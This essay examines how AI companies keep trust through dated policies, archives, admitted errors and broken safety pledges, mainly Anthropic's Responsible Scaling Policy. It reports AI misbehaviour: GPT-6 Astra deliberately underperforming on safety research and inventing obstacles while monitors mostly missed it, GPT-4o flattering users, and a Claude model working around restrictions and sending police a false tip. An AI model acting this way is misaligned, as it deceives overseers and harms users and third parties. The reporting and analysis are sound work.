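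None of this is direct evidence that dating a claim preserves trust. The two studies of guidance measured forecasts and bond yields, and bond traders pay attention to wording that most people skip because they lose money if they misread a central bank. No published experiment seems to have given one group a dated claim and another the same claim without a date, then compared their trust after the claim failed. Nobody appears to have tested whether an archive of old versions helps either, and it could even do harm by making reversals easier to find. The main argument for both practices is that they let specialists check a company's claims.

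### Anthropic's policy archive

Anthropic posts every version of its RSP with the date it took effect. For some versions, it also posts a "redline", a copy with the changes marked. As of the May 2026 update, the archive contained the following:

| Version | In force from | Mark-up | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | None needed | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | No | New approach to safety levels |
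| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No | Added a weapons threshold and split the one for AI research |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Yes | Narrowed a security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Yes | Clarified the threshold for AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Yes | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Yes | Revised the threshold for novel weapons |

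The two largest changes, versions 2.0 and 3.0, have no mark-up, possibly because a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be mostly crossed-out text. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of past changes, and the company explained its reasons for the rewrite separately. But to find out what happened to a particular promise, a reader must compare two long documents. A table listing each old commitment beside its replacement, or the word "dropped", would have been more useful than a mark-up. Readers could then have easily seen that version 3.0 withdrew the pledge to pause. But Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models.

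Readers can suspect a company of hiding a change even when it marks the change up. Anthropic published version 2.2 with a date and the change marked, but described it as a minor revision of a footnote and left readers to work out that it mattered. Previously, the only insiders excluded from the threats covered by the security standard for its more dangerous models were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer covered a skilled employee stealing a model alone. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated that standard. A commenter under Lovely's article wrote that Anthropic had "quietly weakened" its security requirements.

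### Changes that outsiders found

Lovely's article is mainly about an older promise. In 2023 Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In May 2025 it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and Lovely found no public definition of ASL-4 in the then-current policy.

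An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After he published, Anthropic added that its policy did define which abilities would call for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original commitment was more specific because it also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the threshold. He seems to be right about that. He also corrected his first version, which had been too harsh about the version history. The main history did not mention the dropped promise, but a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it.

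Anthropic had therefore disclosed the change, but in a place where few people would look, and seven months passed before a journalist made it widely known. The disclosure helped the company less than an announcement would have, because a reader who learns of a dropped promise from a critic also learns that the company did not think it worth publicizing. Companies now have less discretion, since California law requires large developers to publish material changes to their frameworks with a justification.

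In Google's case a document was missing, so there was no earlier wording to compare. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) traces three relevant commitments that the company had made before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in late March 2025. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on the safety tests and significant limitations of major new models. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google's spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release, but did not answer when asked whether it had given the model to British or American government evaluators.

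None of the commitments that Nolan and Kahn quote has a deadline, so Google could call the card "forthcoming" without contradicting anything it had signed. Most people would expect a safety report to appear with the model, since its purpose is to inform those deciding whether to use it. Google published a first report in April, which Lovely calls light on details. If Google had promised to publish on the day of release, the delay would have been a clear breach rather than a matter for weeks of argument, and it might not have happened. Earlier that year, OpenAI had also released its Deep Research model weeks before publishing the system card.

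### Grades on the Safety Roadmap

Since February 2026, Anthropic has had to publish its non-binding safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and it has promised to "openly grade" its progress against them. It has also said it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot meet it. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording of each goal, so outsiders can compare the grades with the goals as first written.

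| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Completed by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on keeping user data | 1 April 2026 | High | Completed on 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | None given | Fulfilled, as of 8 July |
| Plan for extreme security, first phase | 15 May, moved to 30 September 2026 | None given | "Broadly achieved" |
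| Build a way to verify which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | None given | Prototype running |
| Check training and behavior against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Moderate to high | Retired on 19 October, partly unmet |
| Beat the bug bounty at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Completed on 6 October |

The grades are in words, and the last goal has the most evidence. Anthropic compared its automated system with the best human bounty submissions on eight questions and three generations of filters, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system won 23 and tied one. It took a day or two each time, while the bounty took weeks or months. Outsiders have only Anthropic's summary so far, though the company plans a fuller account.

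The most informative entry is the retired one. Anthropic had planned to check its training data regularly against Claude's constitution, its statement of how its models should behave. It had also planned to challenge its own arguments that the models are aligned by building deliberately misaligned ones. It reported in October that it had done the second "not as extensively as we had intended". It had also stopped running the data check routinely, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic's stated confidence was a poor guide to which parts of the plan it would complete. It had been highly confident of the parts that did not involve interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), but fell short on one of them. It had been only moderately confident of the interpretability work, which it now reports using in all recent system cards.

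Anthropic gave a reason for dropping the data check but none for the shortfall in the other work, so readers cannot tell whether it kept its promise not to soften goals it fails to meet. It handled the security plan better, announcing the delay ten days before the deadline and explaining that it was moving staff to more urgent security work.

Keeping the old wording also lets readers see changes that a summary would hide. Anthropic first promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July it "clarified" that the 90 days run from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. Because training comes before deployment, the new deadline can fall months later than the old one. Anthropic also logged a typing error that gave a deadline as 15 September instead of 30 September. Without that record, a suspicious reader might have thought the company had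 missed the deadline.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts aspirational goals alongside hard commitments but objects that the policy no longer has any hard commitments. The goals still produce a record, which undated commitments often don't. Some goals are harder to fail than others. One calls for Anthropic to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal for governing the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to, so Anthropic would fail only by publishing neither. Anthropic (2026) also redacts parts of the public Roadmap to protect its defenses, which limits what outsiders can check about the security goals.

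### A goal for 2027

One prominent dated goal never went into the Roadmap. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the same essay he made a more ambitious personal forecast, betting strongly that a true "MRI for AI" could diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. A critic who applied the company's 2027 date to that forecast would judge him wrong several years too early.

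Within weeks, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, challenged the goal in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), arguing that interpretability methods would not provide highly reliable safeguards. He later added a note at the top admitting that he had argued against a stronger claim than Amodei had made, and apologized. He could make that correction because Amodei's exact words were still available.

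Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into components that people can interpret. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reports that over the previous year the team had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only their text may miss problems. Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have done better, and Anthropic uses them in its monitoring, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

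This changes the method without formally withdrawing the goal. Detecting most problems does not require understanding the whole model, and the new work targets detection more directly than the old work did. The shift casts more doubt on the hope of a complete "MRI", though Amodei's forecast for that does not come due until 2030 at the earliest. It also does not look like an excuse peculiar to Anthropic, since Nanda, Engels and colleagues had announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

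Whether Anthropic meets the goal depends partly on how one reads it. If "by 2027" means before the year begins, the company has less than a month left, and a tool that is not reliable enough to be a main defense probably does not "reliably detect most model problems". If it means before the year ends, the company has about thirteen months. Amodei also did not say which problems count, what share of them a method must catch, or how often it must catch them to be reliable. Anthropic could still settle this by publishing a list of planted flaws and the detection rate it would count as success, if it does so before it knows the result.

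## Admitting errors and bad results

An archive of old claims lets outsiders find a company's mistakes. A company can also announce them itself, by correcting something it said or by publishing a result that reflects badly on its models. Such an admission is a reason to think the company is honest, but it also tells people about a failure they might never have heard of, so it can lower the company's credibility overall.

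### Scientists who admit flaws

Much of the experimental evidence concerns scientists. In *Disclose your flaws!* (2016), Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme had people read a science blogger's bold claim and then a correction, written either by the blogger or, in nearly the same words, by somebody else. Glessmer (2024), in *Revisiting the Hendriks et al. (2016) trust model*, recounts that the blogger seemed less expert in both cases. But bloggers who corrected themselves seemed more honest and better intentioned.

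The blogger had overgeneralized someone's results, which is a flaw in communication. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) tested admissions of flaws in the research itself. In the first study, 337 German speakers read an interview with a fictitious psychologist about one of his old experiments. He said either that he now doubted the findings because the experiment had weaknesses, or that he had no doubts because it had none. The self-critical version raised ratings of his integrity and benevolence by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a six-point scale and did not lower ratings of his expertise.

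That comparison cannot show whether he gained trust by admitting weaknesses or lost it by denying them. In their second study, Altenmüller and colleagues added a version in which the researcher did not mention doubts. The table gives the average ratings from 288 people.

| Rating (1–6) | Insisted he had no doubts | Did not mention doubts | Admitted doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
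| Integrity and benevolence | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Credibility of his future findings | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

The researcher lost trust by calling his findings definite. Admitting doubts had no clear effect compared with not mentioning them, since chance could explain the small differences between those two versions. However, he only called his findings preliminary, which is a much milder admission than saying he had made a serious mistake. The participants were also mostly students and graduates, who may think better of self-critical scientists than other people do.

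Altenmüller and colleagues suggest that the researcher in their first study kept his reputation for expertise because he attributed his doubts to what he had since learned about methods, and so seemed to have become more expert. The blogger lost that reputation, perhaps because the error looked like carelessness that could happen again. Anthropic's missing filters would look more like the blogger's error.

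Promising reforms had a larger effect than self-criticism. In the first study, a researcher who expressed no doubts about his old work scored 2.83 for the credibility of his future findings if he refused to adopt reforms such as publishing his data. He scored 4.26 if he promised to adopt some of them and 4.22 if he promised many. People apparently rewarded the promise without caring much about its size, and they rated him before he could act on it. A company could exploit this by promising a small reform with every admission.

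Adam Fetterman's team tested plain admissions of error in five experiments with 2,420 Americans, according to the University of Houston's *Common*. Participants read a news article about a scientist whose finding another researcher had failed to reproduce. The scientist either replied "it looks like I was wrong about the effect", stood by the finding or declined to comment. Participants rated scientists who admitted being wrong higher than the others for integrity, benevolence and even expertise.

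Admissions earned the scientist goodwill but did not significantly raise trust in science as a whole. In the last experiment, they slightly lowered support for government funding of science compared with an article in which nobody had asked the scientist to respond. If companies are like scientists in this respect, one that admits an error may improve its own standing without making people more willing to believe its competitors.

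Politicians may also benefit from admitting errors. Henderson, Evans and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 736 people, who read invented stories about Republican and Democratic politicians, including Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Whatever their own politics, people tended to rate politicians who admitted being wrong as more competent than those who refused.

### Failures of competence and of integrity

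In all these experiments the speaker had been mistaken, but an apology can work differently when people suspect dishonesty. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed 200 business students a video of a job interview with a tax accountant. The recruiter told her that her references said she had filed a tax return understating a client's income. In one version they said she had not known the tax rules, and in another they said she had done it on purpose. She then either apologized and promised it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

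Students generally trusted the job candidate more if she apologized for an alleged failure of competence, but more if she denied an alleged failure of integrity. The pattern was strong in ratings of her integrity, weaker in the students' willingness to hire her, and absent from ratings of her competence. Neither response fully restored the trust that people in a separate pilot study had felt before they heard the allegation.

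Kim and colleagues explain this by noting that able people sometimes perform badly, so one poor performance is weak evidence of incompetence. But people assume honest people do not cheat even when they could, so they treat one dishonest act as strong evidence of bad character.

Bayes' rule can show how large the difference might be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competent accountant files a wrong return 20% of the time and an incompetent one 40% of the time. Someone who is 50% confident that an accountant is competent should drop to 33% after she admits to one wrong return. If an honest accountant would falsify a return 1% of the time and a dishonest one 20% of the time, someone who is 50% confident that she is honest should drop to about 5% after she admits to falsifying one. A promise to improve can restore confidence in her competence much more easily than confidence in her honesty.

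The result gives a guilty speaker a reason to lie. In a second study, with 444 students, Kim and colleagues added an official ruling that the accountant was either guilty or innocent. When the accountant was found guilty, an apology generally left more trust than a denial. But for failures of integrity, a guilty accountant who had denied the accusation did hardly any worse on most measures than one who had apologized. Kim and colleagues call this an irrational reward for false denials and suggest that managers place more trust in people who have been honest.

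The students were judging a stranger in a video, but results for organizations are mixed. *Denial outperforms apology*, by Fuoli et al., reports in its title that denial did better for companies facing accusations about their integrity. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 people, found that an apology after an ethical failure helped restore trust because people found it more credible than an excuse or a refusal to apologize. But the apology also hindered that recovery, probably by making people hold the organization more responsible.

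Many failures at AI companies could fall into either category. A sympathetic reader will see the missing filters as an oversight, while a hostile one will suspect that Anthropic did not want to pay for checking. Kim and colleagues make the same point about their accountant, whose tax return was identical in both versions. An admission that a pledge was a mistake, like the one about Anthropic's pledge to pause, is especially open to the hostile reading because the company chose both to make the pledge and to drop it.

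### A denial that proves false

Kim and colleagues measured trust only once after the lie came out, but a Chinese experiment followed people for longer. Wang and colleagues told one group of a rumor about the government's car registration policy, according to Big Think's *Study*. A second group also read the government's denial, and a third learned that the denied rumor was true.

At first, the denial made people who read it believe the rumor less. Those who learned the truth believed the denial less and were slightly less satisfied with how the government handled car registration. Three weeks later, Wang and colleagues showed these people and a group of newcomers a new rumor and a new denial. The people who had learned that the first denial was false were much less likely than the newcomers to believe the new one, and were again less satisfied.

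The newcomers differed from the others both in what they knew about the false denial and in not having answered an earlier survey. People who return after three weeks may not be typical of those who started. The researchers also point out that Chinese citizens rarely see an official denial proved false, so the experience may be unusually memorable. Another false denial could matter less in a country where journalists expose them every month.

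Still, the experiment shows a harm from lying that a single rating doesn't measure. A job applicant may never meet the same recruiter again, so a lie that does the applicant little harm at the time may never do more. But AI companies speak to the same specialists, officials and customers every few weeks, and a false denial would make all their later reassurances harder to believe.

### Telling people before someone else does

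Trial lawyers call it "stealing thunder" when a defendant reveals damaging evidence before the prosecution can. *Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) describes experiments in which mock jurors found such defendants more credible and were less inclined to convict them. In another experiment, people liked a politician who revealed his own scandal almost as much as one with no scandal.

Fennis and Stroebe then tested companies by giving 65 students at a Dutch university a newspaper article about a fictitious drug firm whose cholesterol medicine could cause headaches. In one version the firm announced this at a press conference, and in the other an outside agency discovered it. Afterwards the students could order a free health-check CD-ROM made by the same firm. When the firm had announced the problem, 20 of 34 students (59%) ordered one, compared with 4 of 31 (13%) when the agency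 had discovered it.

With so few students, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 66 percentage points. Ordering a free disc also takes little trust, but it is an action, whereas most of the other experiments only collected ratings.

In two further experiments, disclosure helped only companies with a poor reputation. Fennis and Stroebe suggest that people take more notice when a distrusted company speaks against its own interest because they don't expect it to. They also suggest that exposure by others does such a company more harm because people suspect it of hiding things. By this reasoning, an AI company known for publishing its failures would get little credit for publishing another, while a secretive competitor could gain more by publishing its first.

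Other research has found limits to this advantage. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that revealing a crisis first was effective when readers were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Specialists who read AI companies' reports usually are aware of this. The kind of crisis may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure* found that brands benefited from revealing moral failings but not from revealing harmful products, although the headaches in the Dutch experiment were a product problem.

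### The parts of an admission

In a useful admission, the company explains what it had claimed, what was wrong, how it found out, who was affected, what it will change, and how long it took to tell people. Researchers have tested some of these parts.

*Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues in which an admission was more effective when it included specific details of the wrongdoing. A company often lacks those details in the first days, so Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues tested whether it helps to explain the admission itself. In their main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about a politician whose team had accepted a donation from a prohibited donor. Some learned this from an oversight committee and others from the politician. Some of his statements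 also explained why he was coming forward, and some added that his team had found the donation through an extensive investigation.

In this and five similar experiments, both kinds of explanation made the speaker seem more trustworthy and credible, though not more expert. They helped even when he did nothing to repair the damage. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues warn that the true explanation may be unflattering, for instance if an employee threatened to go public or the company found the fault by luck. A company that gives explanations only when they are flattering would be using the same technique to mislead.

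An admission of error should include the earlier claim, because otherwise readers can't tell how much the company's position has changed. Anthropic's August 2026 correction did this well by giving both the old and new ratings for biological weapons. People who were affected need to know what happened so that they can protect themselves or check for damage, whether or not telling them restores trust.

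The delay in disclosing an error includes the time a company takes to notice it and the time it then takes to report it. Anthropic's filters were off for about eleven months before the company noticed, which reflects on how well it monitored its own systems. It published the correction about four months later, and that delay reflects on how willing or ready it was to tell people. If a company gives only the date of its announcement, readers can't tell how long either step took.

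### Three company disclosures

After withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and then a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, about things its Claude models had done on real websites. On 4 November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about its model GPT-6 Astra.

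| | OpenAI on GPT-4o | Anthropic on real websites | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier picture | The chief executive had announced a better "personality" | Three known incidents in 141,006 test runs | Essentially no such problem in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol |
| What went wrong | The model flattered users | Claude took unintended actions, mostly by working around a restriction | The model did worse work on some safety research without saying so |
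| How it came to light | Users complained in public | Anthropic investigated its tests and internal use | Staff saw the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles |
| Who was affected | ChatGPT users | Website owners, including US government agencies | OpenAI's own safety research |
| Response or cause | Old version restored, and behavior problems can now block a launch | Live internet access suspended for all internal evaluations | Exact cause not found |
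| Time to disclosure | Four days to the first account, a week to the fuller one | More than two months for an incident in July | No clear starting date, because the problem grew during training |

OpenAI was fastest with GPT-4o, but it had little choice. Millions of people were using the model and posting examples of its flattery, so the problem was already public. Outsiders learned only from OpenAI's fuller account that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behavior was slightly off, and that OpenAI had released it anyway because users in a trial liked it. OpenAI wrote that "this was the wrong call". It also explained that none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured flattery, and that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem.

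This explanation makes the failure look mainly like one of competence, because OpenAI relied on the wrong evidence. Someone who distrusts the company could read the same facts as a decision to put popularity above users' interests. OpenAI's account helped readers on both sides because it described the decision in enough detail for them to argue about it.

Anthropic's report led to a complaint from the Philadelphia police, one of the organizations affected. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic called the overall impact of the actions it reported minimal, and this tip had been marked as spam. The tip may have done no harm, but the police still had reason to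 want to know within days that an AI system was sending them false information about murders.

Anthropic's admission also included a new safety statement, its description of the impact. A company is badly placed to judge the harm it has done to others, so this description would have been more credible coming from the owners of the websites. The suspension of internet access is better evidence that Anthropic took the problem seriously, since the company gave up realistic test conditions. The report is also relevant to Congressman Casar's question about further incidents, since Claude had evidently done other things that the company did not intend.

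OpenAI's November report disclosed a bad result that outsiders would have had difficulty finding, though it corrected no prominent claim. On matched coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as research on making models more capable. OpenAI also said that its monitors had mostly missed the behavior, which makes the company look less competent and which it had an obvious interest in leaving out. Readers can compare these figures with those OpenAI reports for its next model, which they could not do if it had written only that performance was "somewhat lower".

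### Whether candor costs more than silence

Candid companies seem to attract more criticism than silent ones because they publish more that people can object to. Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 drew questions from a congressman and a complaint from the police, and its system card for Fable 5 started a backlash. *How to tell the crisis* notes that organizations often hesitate to disclose violations for fear of social and legal consequences, even though crisis managers usually recommend quick and full disclosure.

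Finding out whether companies are penalized for candor would require comparing similar failures, some that companies revealed and some that others exposed. Nobody seems to have done this for AI companies. Counting criticisms isn't enough, because critics can write only about failures they know of, and a silent company's failures are mostly unknown. Silence can also draw criticism. When Google said nothing about its Gemini 2.5 Pro tests, journalists wrote about the missing model card for weeks.

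The experiments on stealing thunder do make this comparison, and they mostly favor candor. But they assume that the news comes out. A company deciding whether to speak also has to consider that it might not. If an admission costs d in lost trust, exposure by someone else costs e, and the probability of exposure is p, then silence has an expected cost of p × e, and disclosure is cheaper when

p > d / e.

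Suppose, using invented numbers, that admitting a failure lowers trust in a company by 4 points and being exposed lowers it by 10. Disclosure then preserves more trust on average if the chance of exposure is above 40%. If exposure also makes people doubt the company's later statements, as in the Chinese experiment, the loss might rise to 16 points, and the threshold would fall to 25%. For failures of integrity, the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that confessing may lower trust about as much as a lie that comes out, in which case the threshold is close to 100%. This shows why a company might admit a faulty test but conceal a deliberate deception. If trust is its only concern, it has the least incentive to confess deception, which the public most needs to know about.

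Silence can also damage trust when people notice it. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, ran two laboratory studies with participants from two countries and found that declining to respond to an accusation was a poor choice for both kinds of failure. Silence, like an apology, leaves the suspicion of guilt in place and, like a denial, gives no sign that the speaker will improve. In Fetterman's experiments, scientists who declined to comment also seemed less trustworthy than those who admitted being wrong.

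*Study suggests hiding personal information judged the worst by others* (2016) reports a similar result for individuals. People often chose to withhold embarrassing facts such as drug use or poor grades, but observers thought better of those who revealed them. One of the researchers, John, told the Harvard Gazette (2016) that the finding applies only when people expect disclosure, for example after a direct question. A company that has never published an incident report may therefore lose little by not publishing one, but the absence becomes suspicious once customers, competitors or the law have made such reports normal.

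Companies may also overestimate the penalty for admitting errors and bad results. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) surveyed 281 published scientists for *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* and found that they expected a failed replication to damage a scientist's reputation more than it did. Admitting the error did less harm than refusing to. These scientists were judging colleagues' work, much as specialists judge AI companies' reports. Mowshowitz reacted similarly, in a single example, when his opinion of Anthropic improved slightly after its August report.

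None of these studies tested repeated admissions. A reader who sees a company's fifth incident report in a year cannot tell from the reports alone whether the company searches carefully or has many incidents. It helps if the company says how much it checked. Readers can compare three incidents in 141,006 test runs with a competitor's rate, but "three incidents" alone could mean that the company checked everything or almost nothing.

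## Safety pledges kept, weakened and withdrawn

A company that wrongly calls a risk "low" can correct the rating, but a broken pledge is harder to put right because people may have acted on it. Australians who took out mortgages because they expected low interest rates until 2024 could not undo them when the Reserve Bank raised rates early. Someone who joined an AI company because it had promised to stop at a certain level of danger cannot get back the years they spent working there. A legislator who relied on voluntary promises may have missed the chance to pass a law.

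Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, so that those companies will copy it. If safety practices attract staff, promises of them probably do too, which tempts a company to promise more than it can deliver.

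A company also has more control over whether it keeps its pledges than over whether its claims prove true. A risk rating can turn out wrong because a model behaved in ways no one expected, but a company usually breaks a pledge by choice. Audiences may therefore see a broken pledge as a failure of integrity, which the experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest is harder to repair than a failure of competence.

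### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what all 16 had done to meet the commitments.

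The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the original wording, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its AI systems. For each question, they searched for documents the company had published by the end of 2024 and gave it a point if those documents showed it had done what it promised. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

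Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model. The average for this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 largely do not develop models, and others may keep their security measures secret to avoid helping attackers. A zero means that a company published no adequate evidence, so a company could score zero without breaking its promise, and only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information.

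The scores also cannot show that the pledges changed anything, because a company may have earned its points for things it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within six months what they did to fulfill each commitment and whether they would have done it without the pledge.

Vague wording made the commitments hard to score. Companies promised, for instance, to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The July version also covered only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier". If "current" meant the time of each release, the commitments would never have applied to a company that always stayed slightly behind the leaders. In September the White House changed the comparison to the company's own best model.

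### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader, grading nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 using 37 indicators, and seven outside experts then assigned the grades.

| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
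|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

The reviewers said the top four companies' retreat from their pledges to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse its change. Yet Anthropic kept its overall grade and got the best grade for its framework. Companies score points in the index for detailed policies and good model testing, so a company can rank first in the same year it withdraws its best-known promise.

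The institute also grades companies partly on their cooperation with its own work. Two of its 37 indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Outsiders can't work out how much these two indicators matter, because the reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest overall scores. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, or the answers may have earned them credit that the other companies could not get.

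### Anthropic's promise to pause

Neither set of scores shows how a single pledge changed over time. Anthropic's pledge to pause is the best-documented case. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety procedures required for the models' level of danger. The pledge remained in substance through *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before Anthropic rewrote the policy. That version described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.

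The pledge always had an exception. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally wrote that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, required only that another developer be about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation. Anthropic had also always reserved the right to revise the policy.

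Some Anthropic employees described the pledge to outsiders as much firmer than this. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which a critic said the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to a mast, like Ulysses passing the Sirens. Some said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

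Hubinger's comment is public, while the source for the conversations is Habryka's own account. But Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, largely agrees with Habryka about the general impression. He writes that much of the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 presented the commitments as far firmer than they later proved to be, and that this showed poor judgment, including his own. He thinks Hubinger's comment is a bad example of this, because Hubinger was not discussing how binding the pledge was. Hubinger says he meant only that the policy clearly stated where the lines were, not that they would never move.

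Anthropic had also broken smaller promises in the policy. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the specified tests of autonomy, and run others without standard techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. In one area, its tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk. In the same update, it relaxed several of the requirements, including by doubling the interval between tests from three months to six. It gave a plausible reason, that frequent deadlines led to rushed testing, but when a company loosens a rule while admitting a breach, it is hard for readers to tell whether the rule was flawed or just inconvenient.

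### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Before | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause whenever safeguards fall short | Delay only in certain situations involving competitors |
| Future safeguards | Specified for two levels ahead | Specified for the next level |
| Protection against theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment | Recommendation for the whole industry |
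| Models that could replace junior researchers | Anthropic must publish a case that it has reduced the risks | No separate threshold |
| Overall risk | No regular report | A risk report every three to six months |
| Safety goals | No published roadmap | A Roadmap of non-binding goals |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes two narrow situations in which Anthropic would still have to delay, both concerning models that could dramatically speed up AI research. In one, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can already make such an argument, and it must match their safeguards.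 Companies keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic will seldom have the evidence either condition requires.

GovAI notes that Anthropic's old policy started with strict future safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors had weaker ones. The new policy starts with weaker future safeguards, which Anthropic strengthens if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and it committed to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do.

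In April 2026 Anthropic added to its policy that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. Any company is free to do this, so the addition does not commit it to anything. In July it promised to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports, but it also reduced the number of staff who must be shown the unredacted reports, from all employees with regular clearance to at least 200. The July update also revised the threshold for automated research again. The threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant because other sources of progress have slowed.

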